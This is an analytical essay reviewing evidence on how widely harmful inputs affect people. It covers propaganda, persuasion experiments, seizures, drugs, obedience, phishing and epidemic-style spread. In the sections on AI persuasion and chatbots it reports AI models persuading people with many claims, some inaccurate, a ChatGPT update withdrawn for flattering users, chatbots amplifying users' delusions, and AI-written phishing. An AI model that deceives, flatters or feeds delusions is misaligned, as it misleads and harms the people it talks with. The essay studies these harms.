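A similar split appeared in Ukraine in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian television reached some Ukrainian towns near the border but not others because of the terrain. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared how these towns voted in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections, and surveyed individual voters. People who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates moved further in that direction if they could receive Russian television. Those already hostile to Russia either didn't move or moved away. The region had more voters of the first kind, so the broadcasts substantially helped pro-Russian parties overall. Peisakhin and Rozenas attribute this to persuasion rather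 than higher turnout among supporters.

When a message attracts some people and repels others, its average effect depends on who is listening. Suppose it moves sympathisers 10 points towards the sender's view and opponents 5 points away. In a region where 60% are sympathisers, the average person moves 4 points towards the sender. In a region where only 40% are, the average shift is 1 point, even though the message is the same and each group responds to it in the same way.

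The Ukrainians who resisted presumably had the same kinds of brains as those who didn't, but their different loyalties were enough to protect them. Some may have changed the channel, which these studies could miss because they measure who could receive a broadcast more accurately than who listened to it. That could explain why the broadcasts didn't sway some people, but not why they pushed others the opposite way.

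### What Nazi schooling left behind

Schools can expose pupils to propaganda for years. Under the Nazis, pupils learned racial doctrine in almost every subject. They heard more of it in the Hitler Youth, which they had to join, and whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for the effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked thousands of Germans about Jews. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if, on each of three questions, they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale.

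By this definition, about 10% of those born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that the rate was 5.8 percentage points higher in this group than in everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%.

A crude calculation suggests that the schools moved some people's views much further than others'. Across all seven questions about Jews, the 1930s group scored 0.35 points higher on average than other Germans. A quarter of all respondents averaged 4 or more, which suggests that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2. With that spread, moving everyone in the group by 0.35 points should have raised the share of committed anti-Semites from 3.6% to roughly 6.6%, but it rose to 9.4%. The calculation is crude because the two measures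 use different questions.

The increase was greatest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth think people accepted the lessons more readily when these confirmed what their community already believed.

The surveys can show that the damage lasted, but not how far it reached at its height, so we can't conclude that the schools failed on the other 90%. The surveys came half a century after the regime fell, and many people who believed its doctrines in 1944 must have dropped them or learned not to admit to them. Some of the most fanatical were also missing from the surveys. Among men born in the 1920s, who had the same schooling, Voigtländer and Voth found no excess of committed anti-Semites, probably because so many young zealots volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

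### Rwandan radio

In 1994 Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi during the killing. Hills blocked its signal in some places. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this variation to estimate the station's effect, comparing how much of each village had reception with how many of its residents the authorities later prosecuted for violence.

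Where reception of RTLM was one standard deviation better, 12% to 13% more people took part in the genocide. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 people prosecuted. Many of those 51,000 may never have heard it. Among militia members, he attributes 6,000 to broadcasts in their own village and 16,000 to broadcasts in neighbouring villages, whose residents presumably recruited them.

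Rwanda then had about seven million people, so the station moved fewer than one in a hundred of them to violence. That is a tiny share by the measure used for premise 3, but the harm was immense. A message can do such harm without persuading most people if those it does persuade are willing to kill the others.

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that the radio station RTLM mattered as much in the Rwandan genocide as people commonly believe. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he notes that its signal probably didn't cover the whole country, and that most of the killing took place before the most inflammatory broadcasts on record. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said they were recruited in person, usually by an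 official, a local notable or a group of violent men.

Convicted killers may lie about their motives or not know them, as Straus accepts in part. But his findings conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's than they seem to. If radio caused a tenth of the participation, most perpetrators would truthfully say it hadn't influenced them. If it mainly stirred up a few local leaders who then went from house to house, many of the people it affected indirectly would remember only the leaders' visit. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that an estimate of radio's average effect can't refute Straus's main point, that such messages matter only in a wider context of violence.

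Fear probably explains much of what the recruits did. RTLM's message to Hutus was "kill or be killed", and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed them. Straus concludes that radio showed people who was in power and made them think they had fewer choices. Someone who joined a roadblock out of fear may have understood the situation correctly.

### Whether people are hard to fool

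In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to judge what they hear by whether it fits what they already believe, how good the argument is and how far they trust the speaker. He reasons that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them so badly that natural selection would have made them stop listening. On this view, propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells people what they already think or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do. The results from Germany and Ukraine fit this view well.

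Studies of election campaigns support Mercier too. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes changed people's preferences, but the change usually faded before the election.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) found equally weak effects, but concluded that they varied little. They showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats and Republicans responded in much the same way.

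In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that people generally move slightly towards the political information they receive, whatever their starting view. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage and reads evidence in its favour becomes slightly less opposed, and someone who supports it becomes more supportive by about the same amount. The two still disagree about as much as before.

This is hard to reconcile with broadcasts that repelled part of their audience. The most likely explanation is that the two audiences were responding to different things. Coppock's participants mostly read arguments, whereas a Ukrainian watching Russian television in 2014 also knew that the speaker's country had just seized part of Ukraine. People may respond similarly to an argument but in opposite ways to the person making it. The natural experiments also cover months of viewing, during which people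 could choose their programmes and discuss them with like-minded neighbours. If reactions to the speaker explain the difference, hostility to a source protects people only when they know who the source is.

Susceptibility to false news seems to be widespread, but its strength varies between countries, as with the biases in earlier surveys. In a study published in 2023, Antonio Arechar and colleagues asked 34,286 people in 16 countries to judge true and false headlines about Covid-19. The same kinds of people tended to do better almost everywhere, particularly those who reasoned more analytically. But people in some countries, such as India, believed the false headlines much more often than people in others, such as Britain.

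### What small, similar responses add up to

Suppose support for a policy follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 votes for it. If a message raises everyone's support by 2 points, everyone has responded identically, but only the people who started between 48 and 50, about 3% of the total, change their vote. If the message raises everyone's support by 10 points, about 16% change their vote.

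People can respond to a message almost identically without all being won over, because they start with different views. To win over 90% of voters, a message would have to move everyone by about 32 points. No effect measured in the advertising experiments was close to that large.

It would be useful to know whether a much stronger message would also move everyone. Suppose that half the population is immune, and the other half moves twice as far. With an average movement of 10 points, about 14% of people change their vote, which is hard to tell apart from the 16% in the uniform case. With an average of 32 points, the two cases come apart. Support reaches 90% if everyone responds, but stops at about 75% if half are immune. (Both figures ignore the ends of the scale.)

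Coppock's comparisons can't show whether propaganda works on everyone, because they are between the average responses of identifiable groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. If half of each party were immune, the two averages could still be the same. Similar responses across groups suggest that party, age and education don't make people immune, but some less visible difference between individuals might.

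A small uniform effect can also do harm without changing many people's minds. If an advertisement moved 0.7% of voters from one candidate to the other, it would change the margin by 1.4 points and could decide a close election. In a free campaign the other side advertises too, so much of the effect cancels out, which may be one reason Kalla and Broockman found so little effect. When a government has a monopoly on broadcasting, no opponent is on the air to cancel the effect of its propaganda.

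### Arguing with an AI model

Conversations with AI models have moved opinions much further than advertisements do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them of a particular view. The study covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average effect was 9.4 points, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

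The AI models of 2026 are more persuasive than the best human persuaders available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by about 13. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

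The setting explains part of the gap between these results and the election studies. Participants were paid to have the conversation, nobody argued the other side, and the researchers measured most opinions immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested some of the 2025 participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. They also doubt that many people would willingly sit through such long, fact-heavy discussions outside a study.

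In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided the listeners in 14 ways, by politics, psychology and demographics, which produced 49 overlapping groups. AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9 points. This suggests that none of these groups had a strong defence against whatever AI was doing better than people. It doesn't prove that everyone was equally persuadable, because the figures measure AI's lead over humans and not its whole effect.

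Even so, AI failed to convert 52% of the people who started out against the view it was arguing for. The other 48% ended up supporting that view, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's rate is striking for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, though some of those people might have wavered anyway.

AI did better mainly by supplying more information, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use storytelling or appeals to the listener's morals.

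Persuading people with many facts may exploit a flaw in their reasoning, even though people who change their minds after hearing more facts seem to be reasoning properly. Fact-checking rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate, and nearly 30% in the most persuasive set-ups. Those set-ups averaged 22 claims per conversation. Listeners can't check that many in a fast conversation, and they may treat the sheer number as a sign that the case is strong. If so, a persuader could use that habit to sway a great many people. The falsehoods themselves may not have helped. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

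### Whether tailoring helps

If people differed greatly in what persuades them, a persuader who knew his listener should do much better than one who didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2025 experiments by giving some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained models on such information plus nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. By comparison, instructing models to concentrate on facts added 2.29.

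Other experiments have found more benefit from tailoring messages. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents in short online debates when it had basic facts about the other person, but not when it lacked them. Their study had 900 participants, so its estimates are much less precise. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that choosing the best of several messages for each kind of person could beat sending everyone the same message by 70% or more. That advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested, and sorting people by more than one characteristic didn't increase it.

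The large experiment is the best evidence of the three on this point, and it suggests a shared vulnerability. If tailoring the argument to each listener adds only half a point to an effect of nine, differences between people protect them much less against a single political argument than they did against a single story about a jailed grandson.

But a conversation adapts to the listener even when the model starts with no information about them. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much will hear a reply about cost, and after a few exchanges the model has learned much of what the researchers gave it in the personalised version. A fixed text is a fairer test of a single message for everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another.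 The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and some of the difference must have come from the conversation's greater length.

The small gain from personal facts could also mean that the models had the wrong kind of facts. Age and party say little about how easily someone is frightened or whom they trust. A model with access to years of a person's private messages might find weaknesses that those details don't reveal. If that made it far more persuasive, the similarity in these experiments would be partly a result of how little information the models had.

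## Inputs that work on almost everyone

The most persuasive AI models failed to convert about half of their opponents, and the conversations did those people no obvious harm. Premise 3 requires an input that works on most people at once, and it is frightening only if that input also does serious damage. Many known inputs meet one of these conditions but not both.

### A picture that kills

In 1988 the British writer David Langford published "BLIT", a short story about an image that kills anyone who sees it. Terrorists spray it on walls at night, wearing goggles that distort their view. Langford's essay *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* traces the idea partly to Gödel's theorem, which he had seen described as a Trojan horse that crashes the system of mathematical proof. He imagined a picture that would do the same to the brain's pattern recognition, and he hopes it stays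 fictional.

Gödel's theorem gives little support to the idea of a lethal picture. It shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But a system that can't prove a statement just never produces the proof; it doesn't crash. It is also easy to design a machine that moves on to the next input whatever the last one was. Whether a lethal picture could exist therefore depends on how brains work.

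For an ordinary sight or sound to disable almost everyone, human brains would need to have a state from which they couldn't recover, and the sight or sound would have to push them into it before the victim looked away. The same picture would also have to work on nearly everyone, even though people's brains differ in their fine wiring and people would see it from different distances and angles.

General anaesthetics show that a single input, in a large enough dose, can disable practically anyone. But an anaesthetic travels through the blood and acts directly on molecules that hardly differ between people. A picture can act only through how the brain interprets it, which leaves more room for people to differ. Even in Langford's *comp.basilisk FAQ*, a mock guide from the world of the story, some of the images kill only when reversed or only when not, depending on which half of the victim's brain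 is dominant.

### Harmless illusions

Film is an illusion that works on nearly everyone. The projector shows a series of still pictures, and the audience sees movement. Other illusions work on fewer people than their fame suggests. When Bruno Laeng and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people a motionless dark patch, 86% saw it expand. The Müller-Lyer illusion also varies in strength from person to person.

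People with much the same visual system can still see different colours in the same photograph. In 2015 Rosa Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked about 1,400 people the colours of a dress in a photograph that had spread online. The dress was blue and black, and 57% said so, but 30% saw white and gold. One common explanation is that viewers unconsciously made different assumptions about the lighting.

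### Seven million viewers

On 16 December 1997 Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed red and blue for a few seconds. About seven million children were watching. According to the medical review *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays* (2020), 685 of them, about one in 10,000, went to hospital with suspected seizures, and 150 were admitted.

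Most of the victims had no reason to think they were at risk. In a study of affected children in Aichi prefecture, 98% had suffered a real seizure, and three quarters had no history of epilepsy. Only 27% had another seizure within five years.

More than 12,000 children reportedly had symptoms, but Radford and Bartholomew's *Pokémon Contagion* concludes that epilepsy could explain only a tiny fraction of the cases. It attributes the wider outbreak to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety spreads real symptoms through a group without any physical cause, and argues that dramatic news reports about the seizures set it off.

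Japan's health ministry reported a much higher figure, 10.4% of viewers with some kind of symptom, according to *Dennō Senshi Porygon*, an encyclopedia article named after the episode. That would be about 730,000 of the seven million children, so the ministry presumably counted many headaches and dizzy spells that nobody had reported at the time.

Robert Bartholomew and Simon Wessely concluded in 2002 that no particular kind of person is prone to mass psychogenic illness, so anyone might be susceptible. But a single outbreak can leave most people unaffected. In 1998, a teacher at a Tennessee high school noticed a smell like petrol and felt ill. That day, 99 of the roughly 2,000 pupils and staff, about one in twenty, went to the emergency room. Investigators never found a toxic cause.

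Brighter flashes would probably not have caused seizures in everybody, because most brains seem to lack this sensitivity rather than have a higher threshold for it. To diagnose sensitivity to light, doctors flash a powerful lamp at a patient and record the brain's electrical activity. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives estimates that between 0.3% and 8% of people respond abnormally, and few of those ever have a seizure. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) estimates that flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to one in 4,000 people. At least 92% of people therefore show no abnormal response even to a lamp chosen to produce one.

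### Drugs

Nicotine dependence is widespread and seriously harmful. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain* cites research by Catalina López-Quintero and colleagues in which 67.5% of nicotine users became dependent, compared with 22.7% of alcohol users and 8.9% of cannabis users. In the same research, 20.9% of cocaine users became dependent.

Estimates of how many users become dependent differ a great deal. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* describes an older American survey in which only about 32% of tobacco users and 15% of alcohol users had become dependent. That survey counted people aged 15 to 54 who were already dependent, whereas López-Quintero and colleagues estimated the lifetime chance of becoming dependent. Researchers also disagree about how much someone has to smoke to count as a user.

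All these figures are shares of users, so they can't show how many non-smokers, who are most adults, would become dependent if they started. Many non-smokers may be as vulnerable as smokers but have never taken it up. Others may have tried a cigarette and disliked it, in which case the rate among users overstates how vulnerable people are in general.

Drugs, like anaesthetics, act directly on brain chemistry, so the figures are weak evidence of what a message could do. Dependence also takes many doses to develop, and it can end. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home.

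### Orders and majorities

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of learning. Whenever a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, the volunteer had to give him a stronger electric shock. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, an experimenter told volunteers to continue if they hesitated, and 26 of the 40 volunteers (65%) went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

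Thomas Blass compared repetitions of Milgram's obedience experiment in different countries. On average, 61% of participants obeyed to the end in American studies and 66% in studies elsewhere. Obedience was common in many places, but rates in individual studies ranged from 28% to 91%, depending heavily on the details of the study.

Some of the people who obeyed may have guessed that the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at lower voltages, on average, than those who had doubts. So 65% seems too high an estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request. But Jerry Burger (2009) still found high obedience when he repeated the experiment. He stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70%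 were prepared to go further.

Pressure from peers is weaker. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students gave that answer about 37% of the time, though people answering alone almost never did. About three quarters gave in at least once. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 such studies from 17 countries and found more conformity in countries with more collectivist values, and a decline in the United States since the 1950s. When Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland, the error rate was 33%, falling to 25% when people earned money for correct answers.

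### Phishing

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and the results directly measure f, the share affected, because many people receive the same email.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months. Ten fake emails caught between 1.8% and 30.8% of the people who received them. The average of the ten rates is 12.6% and their variance is 0.0089, so

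ρ = 0.0089 / (0.126 × 0.874) ≈ 0.08.

For these emails, the staff were much closer to independent people (ρ = 0) than to exact copies (ρ = 1). If the share of staff caught by each such email followed a Beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, about one email in 400 would catch more than half the staff, and one in three billion would catch more than 90%. Ten emails are far too few to support that last figure, but they give no evidence that any email works on everybody.

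A patient attacker doesn't need an email that works on almost everyone. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. If each email had caught an independent random selection of employees, the figure would have been nearly two thirds, so the victims overlapped slightly more than they would have by chance. Only 3.5% clicked on four or more emails, and one employee clicked on all of them.

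*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same average click rate, 12.5%, among 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people.

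Personalised phishing emails get more clicks than generic ones, though it is hard to say how many more. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of people clicked on ordinary phishing emails and 54% on personalised ones, whether human experts or AI had written them. The experiment had only 101 participants, split into four groups. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* describes a field experiment with 7,741 people in which personalised AI emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones. Only 10% of recipients clicked on the AI's emails, and 24% on those personalised by people. BIFOLD expects higher rates in ordinary life, because the participants had received security training and knew about the study, and the AI models were simple.

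### Delusions and chatbots

Some people have developed delusions, or become more deluded, during long conversations with chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a typical case as beginning with everyday use and drifting into unusual beliefs that the chatbot affirms and amplifies. It cautions that researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause the illness.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on a study, published in October 2026, in which researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients. According to Lee's Korean article *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), the researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs the patient already held. It seemed to have set off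 symptoms in only three people who had none before. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis.

The true rate is probably higher, because doctors who don't ask about chatbot use won't record it. It must also be higher among heavy users, since many of the 215,712 patients may never have had a long conversation with a chatbot.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. But about 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, so a product that large would have many users with psychosis even if it harmed nobody. The estimate doesn't separate people ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill.

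Doctors can't assume that chatbots put only people with a known mental illness at risk. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found delusions in 55% of them. Only 32% mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. The reports came from people who chose to come forward, so they can't show how common such harm is, but they suggest that some victims had no earlier diagnosis.

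### The shares side by side

| Input | Group | Share affected | Harm | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film seen as movement | Viewers | Nearly all | None | While watching |
| Dark patch that seems to grow | 50 volunteers | 86% | None | While looking |
| Nicotine | Users | 32–68% become dependent | Disease, early death | Often decades |
| Orders to give shocks | Volunteers in Milgram's best-known version | 65% | Distress (grave injury to the victim, had the shocks been real) | About an hour |
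| Unanimous wrong answers | Asch's students | 37% of answers | A wrong answer | Minutes |
| Alcohol | Users | 15–23% become dependent | Disease, accidents | Often years |
| Cocaine | Users | About 21% become dependent | Disease, overdose | Often years |
| Cannabis | Users | About 9% become dependent | Mostly milder | Often years |
| One phishing email | Healthcare staff | 2–31% click | Possible theft of data or money | Until someone repairs the damage |
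| Rumour of poison gas | One school | About 5% | Real but passing symptoms | Mostly hours or days |
| *Pokémon* flashes and the news about them | Child viewers | 10.4% with any symptom, 0.01% to hospital | Headache, rarely a seizure | Usually hours |
| Chatbot conversations | Mental health patients | 0.013% with worse psychosis | Delusions | Poorly measured |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the inputs last anywhere from seconds to years and the groups range from 40 volunteers to seven million children. Still, no input in the table both affects nearly everyone and does serious harm, though nicotine comes closest.

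### Whether reach falls as harm rises

It is better to look at how many people one kind of input affects at each level of harm than to compare rows, which can mislead because films and cigarettes differ in so many ways. After the *Pokémon* broadcast, 10.4% of viewers had some symptom, about 0.17% appeared in reports of illness, 0.01% went to hospital and 0.002% were admitted. In the university phishing tests, people clicked on 12.5% of the emails but gave away a password in only 3% of the cases where one was requested.

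In Milgram's experiments, fewer volunteers obeyed when the victim's suffering was harder to ignore. Obedience fell from about 65% to 40% when the man receiving the shocks sat in the same room as the volunteer, and to 30% when the volunteer had to hold the man's hand against a metal plate.

One explanation is that people notice harm and pull back. They look away from the screen, or distrust a website that requires too much from them. This defence fails against nicotine because its worst effects come decades after the first cigarette, when the smoker is already dependent. An input that does its harm late, or to someone out of sight, could therefore reach far more people than one that hurts at once.

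The evidence is also skewed. Psychologists have tested hundreds of harmless illusions, but no ethics committee would let them test an input that might badly injure most of the people who received it, so the evidence on severe harm comes only from accidents and crimes. The decline in reach is real for the inputs we know, but they aren't a fair sample of everything that could be shown or said to people.

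### Inputs nobody has tried

These figures may leave out the worst inputs because humans have already adapted to them or restricted them. If a common sight in nature had paralysed most of our ancestors, natural selection would have favoured those it didn't affect. Societies also ban or restrict harmful inputs. After the *Pokémon* episode, broadcasters adopted rules on flashing images, and *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that television then caused fewer seizures in Japan. The low rates of recent years are partly a result of those rules.

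The objection is strongest for new inputs, because natural selection can't remove a weakness to something a species has never encountered. Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. No gull has a bill like that, so selection had not removed the chicks' response to it. Our ancestors never watched television, so selection can't have removed any weakness to that either.

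In the 2010s, researchers found that AI vision systems that recognised ordinary photographs very well would misidentify almost any of them after a deliberate change too slight for people to notice. A good record on ordinary inputs can therefore prove little, and if human brains had the same defect, everyday life would not have revealed it.

Pictures altered to mislead AI systems can affect people too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people such pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that the alterations led them to make more mistakes. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the one that an AI system would call a cat, although neither picture showed one. Later in 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo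 reported much stronger effects: small alterations often changed what people thought they saw.

So a computer can find weaknesses in human vision that neither evolution nor ordinary experience had exposed. But the people in these experiments only misnamed a picture and came to no harm. A mind that mistakes a dog for a cat is still working, so a picture that disables people would take more than a stronger version of the same effect.

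Someone looking for a harmful input would normally start with one that works a little and improve it. If disabling pictures were the extreme end of a smooth range, we would expect to have already met milder ones, such as a poster that left a tenth of passers-by confused for an hour. No such picture is on record. This is decent evidence against a smooth range, but not against an isolated defect, which would give no warning before someone found it. Finding one would probably take either enormous luck or an accurate working model of the human brain, which nobody has.

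Companies already run a different kind of search, one not designed to do harm, when they adjust chatbots partly according to which answers users like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval. Flattery pleases many people and any harm it does is slow, so users have little reason to avoid it. If this process ever finds an input that seriously harms most people, the harm is more likely to be gradual, like that of nicotine, than immediate, like that of Langford's picture.

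## When differences between people protect a population

Most documented harmful inputs leave many people unaffected, but that doesn't always make a population safer. Suppose a company has five accountants, each of whom falls for 10% of fraudulent emails. The number of accountants a criminal has to fool determines whether the company is safer if they all fall for the same emails or for different ones.

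### How many people have to fail

Differences between people can make a group more vulnerable when one person's mistake is enough to cause harm. A criminal might send phishing emails to five accountants, each of whom falls for 10% of them and has a password that opens the payroll system. If the accountants are exact copies, they all fall for the same emails, so 10% of the emails let him in. If they fail independently, 41% do (1 − 0.9⁵), about four times as many, because an email that four of them see through may still fool the fifth.

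If each accountant who believes a fake invoice pays $1,000, the average loss is $500 per email whether or not the accountants are copies. The copies lose nothing on nine emails out of ten and $5,000 on the tenth, while the varied group has smaller losses more often.

Variety helps if the criminal has to fool a majority, as when the five accountants vote on where to invest the pension fund. Five copies of one accountant approve 10% of fraudulent investments, compared with 0.9% for five independent accountants. Variety helps most if the criminal has to fool all five, as when a large payment requires every signature. Copies still approve 10% of fraudulent requests, but independent accountants approve only one in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

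The middle column below is for accountants who are partly alike, with the smooth variation and error correlation of 0.2 used earlier.

| What the criminal needs | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly alike (ρ = 0.2) | Exact copies (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one accountant | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| As many as possible (average loss) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 4.8% | 10% |
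| All five | 0.001% | 0.3% | 10% |

When harm begins at a threshold, variety helps only if the threshold is higher than the share of people who usually fail. If 10% of a large, varied population fail on every input, an attack that needs 5% of the population to fail will always work. The same attack would work only a tenth of the time against identical copies that fail on 10% of inputs. Some real thresholds are very low. In Rwanda, RTLM's broadcasts moved fewer than one person in a hundred to violence. Human extinction through bad judgment would probably require failure by either nearly everyone, which variety defends against well, or a few people with terrible weapons, which it defends against poorly.

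A large organisation usually has to worry about a single employee's mistake. Even the weakest fake email in the hospital phishing study would have fooled about 355 people if all 19,500 employees had received it. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends password managers that work only on the genuine site and two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity so that a stolen password alone doesn't open the system. An institution can therefore increase the number of failures needed for a breach without changing how its employees think.

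### When one failure causes another

The accountants never forwarded the emails to one another. Rumours and panics do spread from person to person, so someone who doesn't believe them also protects other people by not passing them on.

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that an epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. R₀ is the value of R when everyone is still susceptible. In the simplest model, an epidemic can't take off once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is half if R₀ is 2 and two thirds if it is 3.

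Suppose that everyone who believes a false warning about bank closures forwards it to five people chosen at random. If everybody is susceptible, R₀ is 5, and the standard formula predicts that more than 99% of people will eventually believe it. If only 30% are susceptible, each believer convinces 1.5 others at first (5 × 0.3), and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 17% of the population. Another 13% would have believed the warning but never receive it, because too many people didn't pass it on. If only 15% are susceptible, R is 0.75, and a chain that starts with one believer dies out after reaching four people on average.

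Slower contact also lowers R, as long as people don't make up for it by spreading the message for longer. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, fitted an epidemic model to about 360,000 tweets from a collection on Covid-19 misinformation. In their basic version, each spreader recruits 0.204 others a day at first and stays active for about a week, which makes R₀ about 1.5. If people passed the claims on a third more slowly, R₀ would fall just below 1. But these figures don't describe false messages in general. In their models of two other collections, the share of users spreading misinformation peaked at 38% and 3%.

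Languages divide a population into groups, and the same condition applies to groups as to individuals: a belief keeps spreading only if each group that catches it passes it to more than one other on average. Suppose the bank warning, with an R of 1.5, convinces 1.7 million of the 10 million people who share a language. If each believer has a one in two million chance of starting an outbreak in another language, the first group causes about 0.9 new outbreaks on average. The warning then dies out between languages, although it spreads well within one. If translation software doubled that chance, the warning would keep spreading between languages. Vegvari and colleagues describe a similar calculation of how many people in other households one infected household infects.

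Differences in susceptibility can protect a population even when no one is completely immune. When some people are much more susceptible than others, an epidemic infects them first, and those who remain are harder to infect. Vegvari and colleagues cite a simple Covid-19 model in which differences in age and social contact lowered the herd immunity threshold to 43%, almost a third less than in a uniform population. *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* describes a more extreme model, in which an infection with an R₀ of 2.5 starts to decline after only 8% of people have caught it. A uniform population would need 60% immunity.

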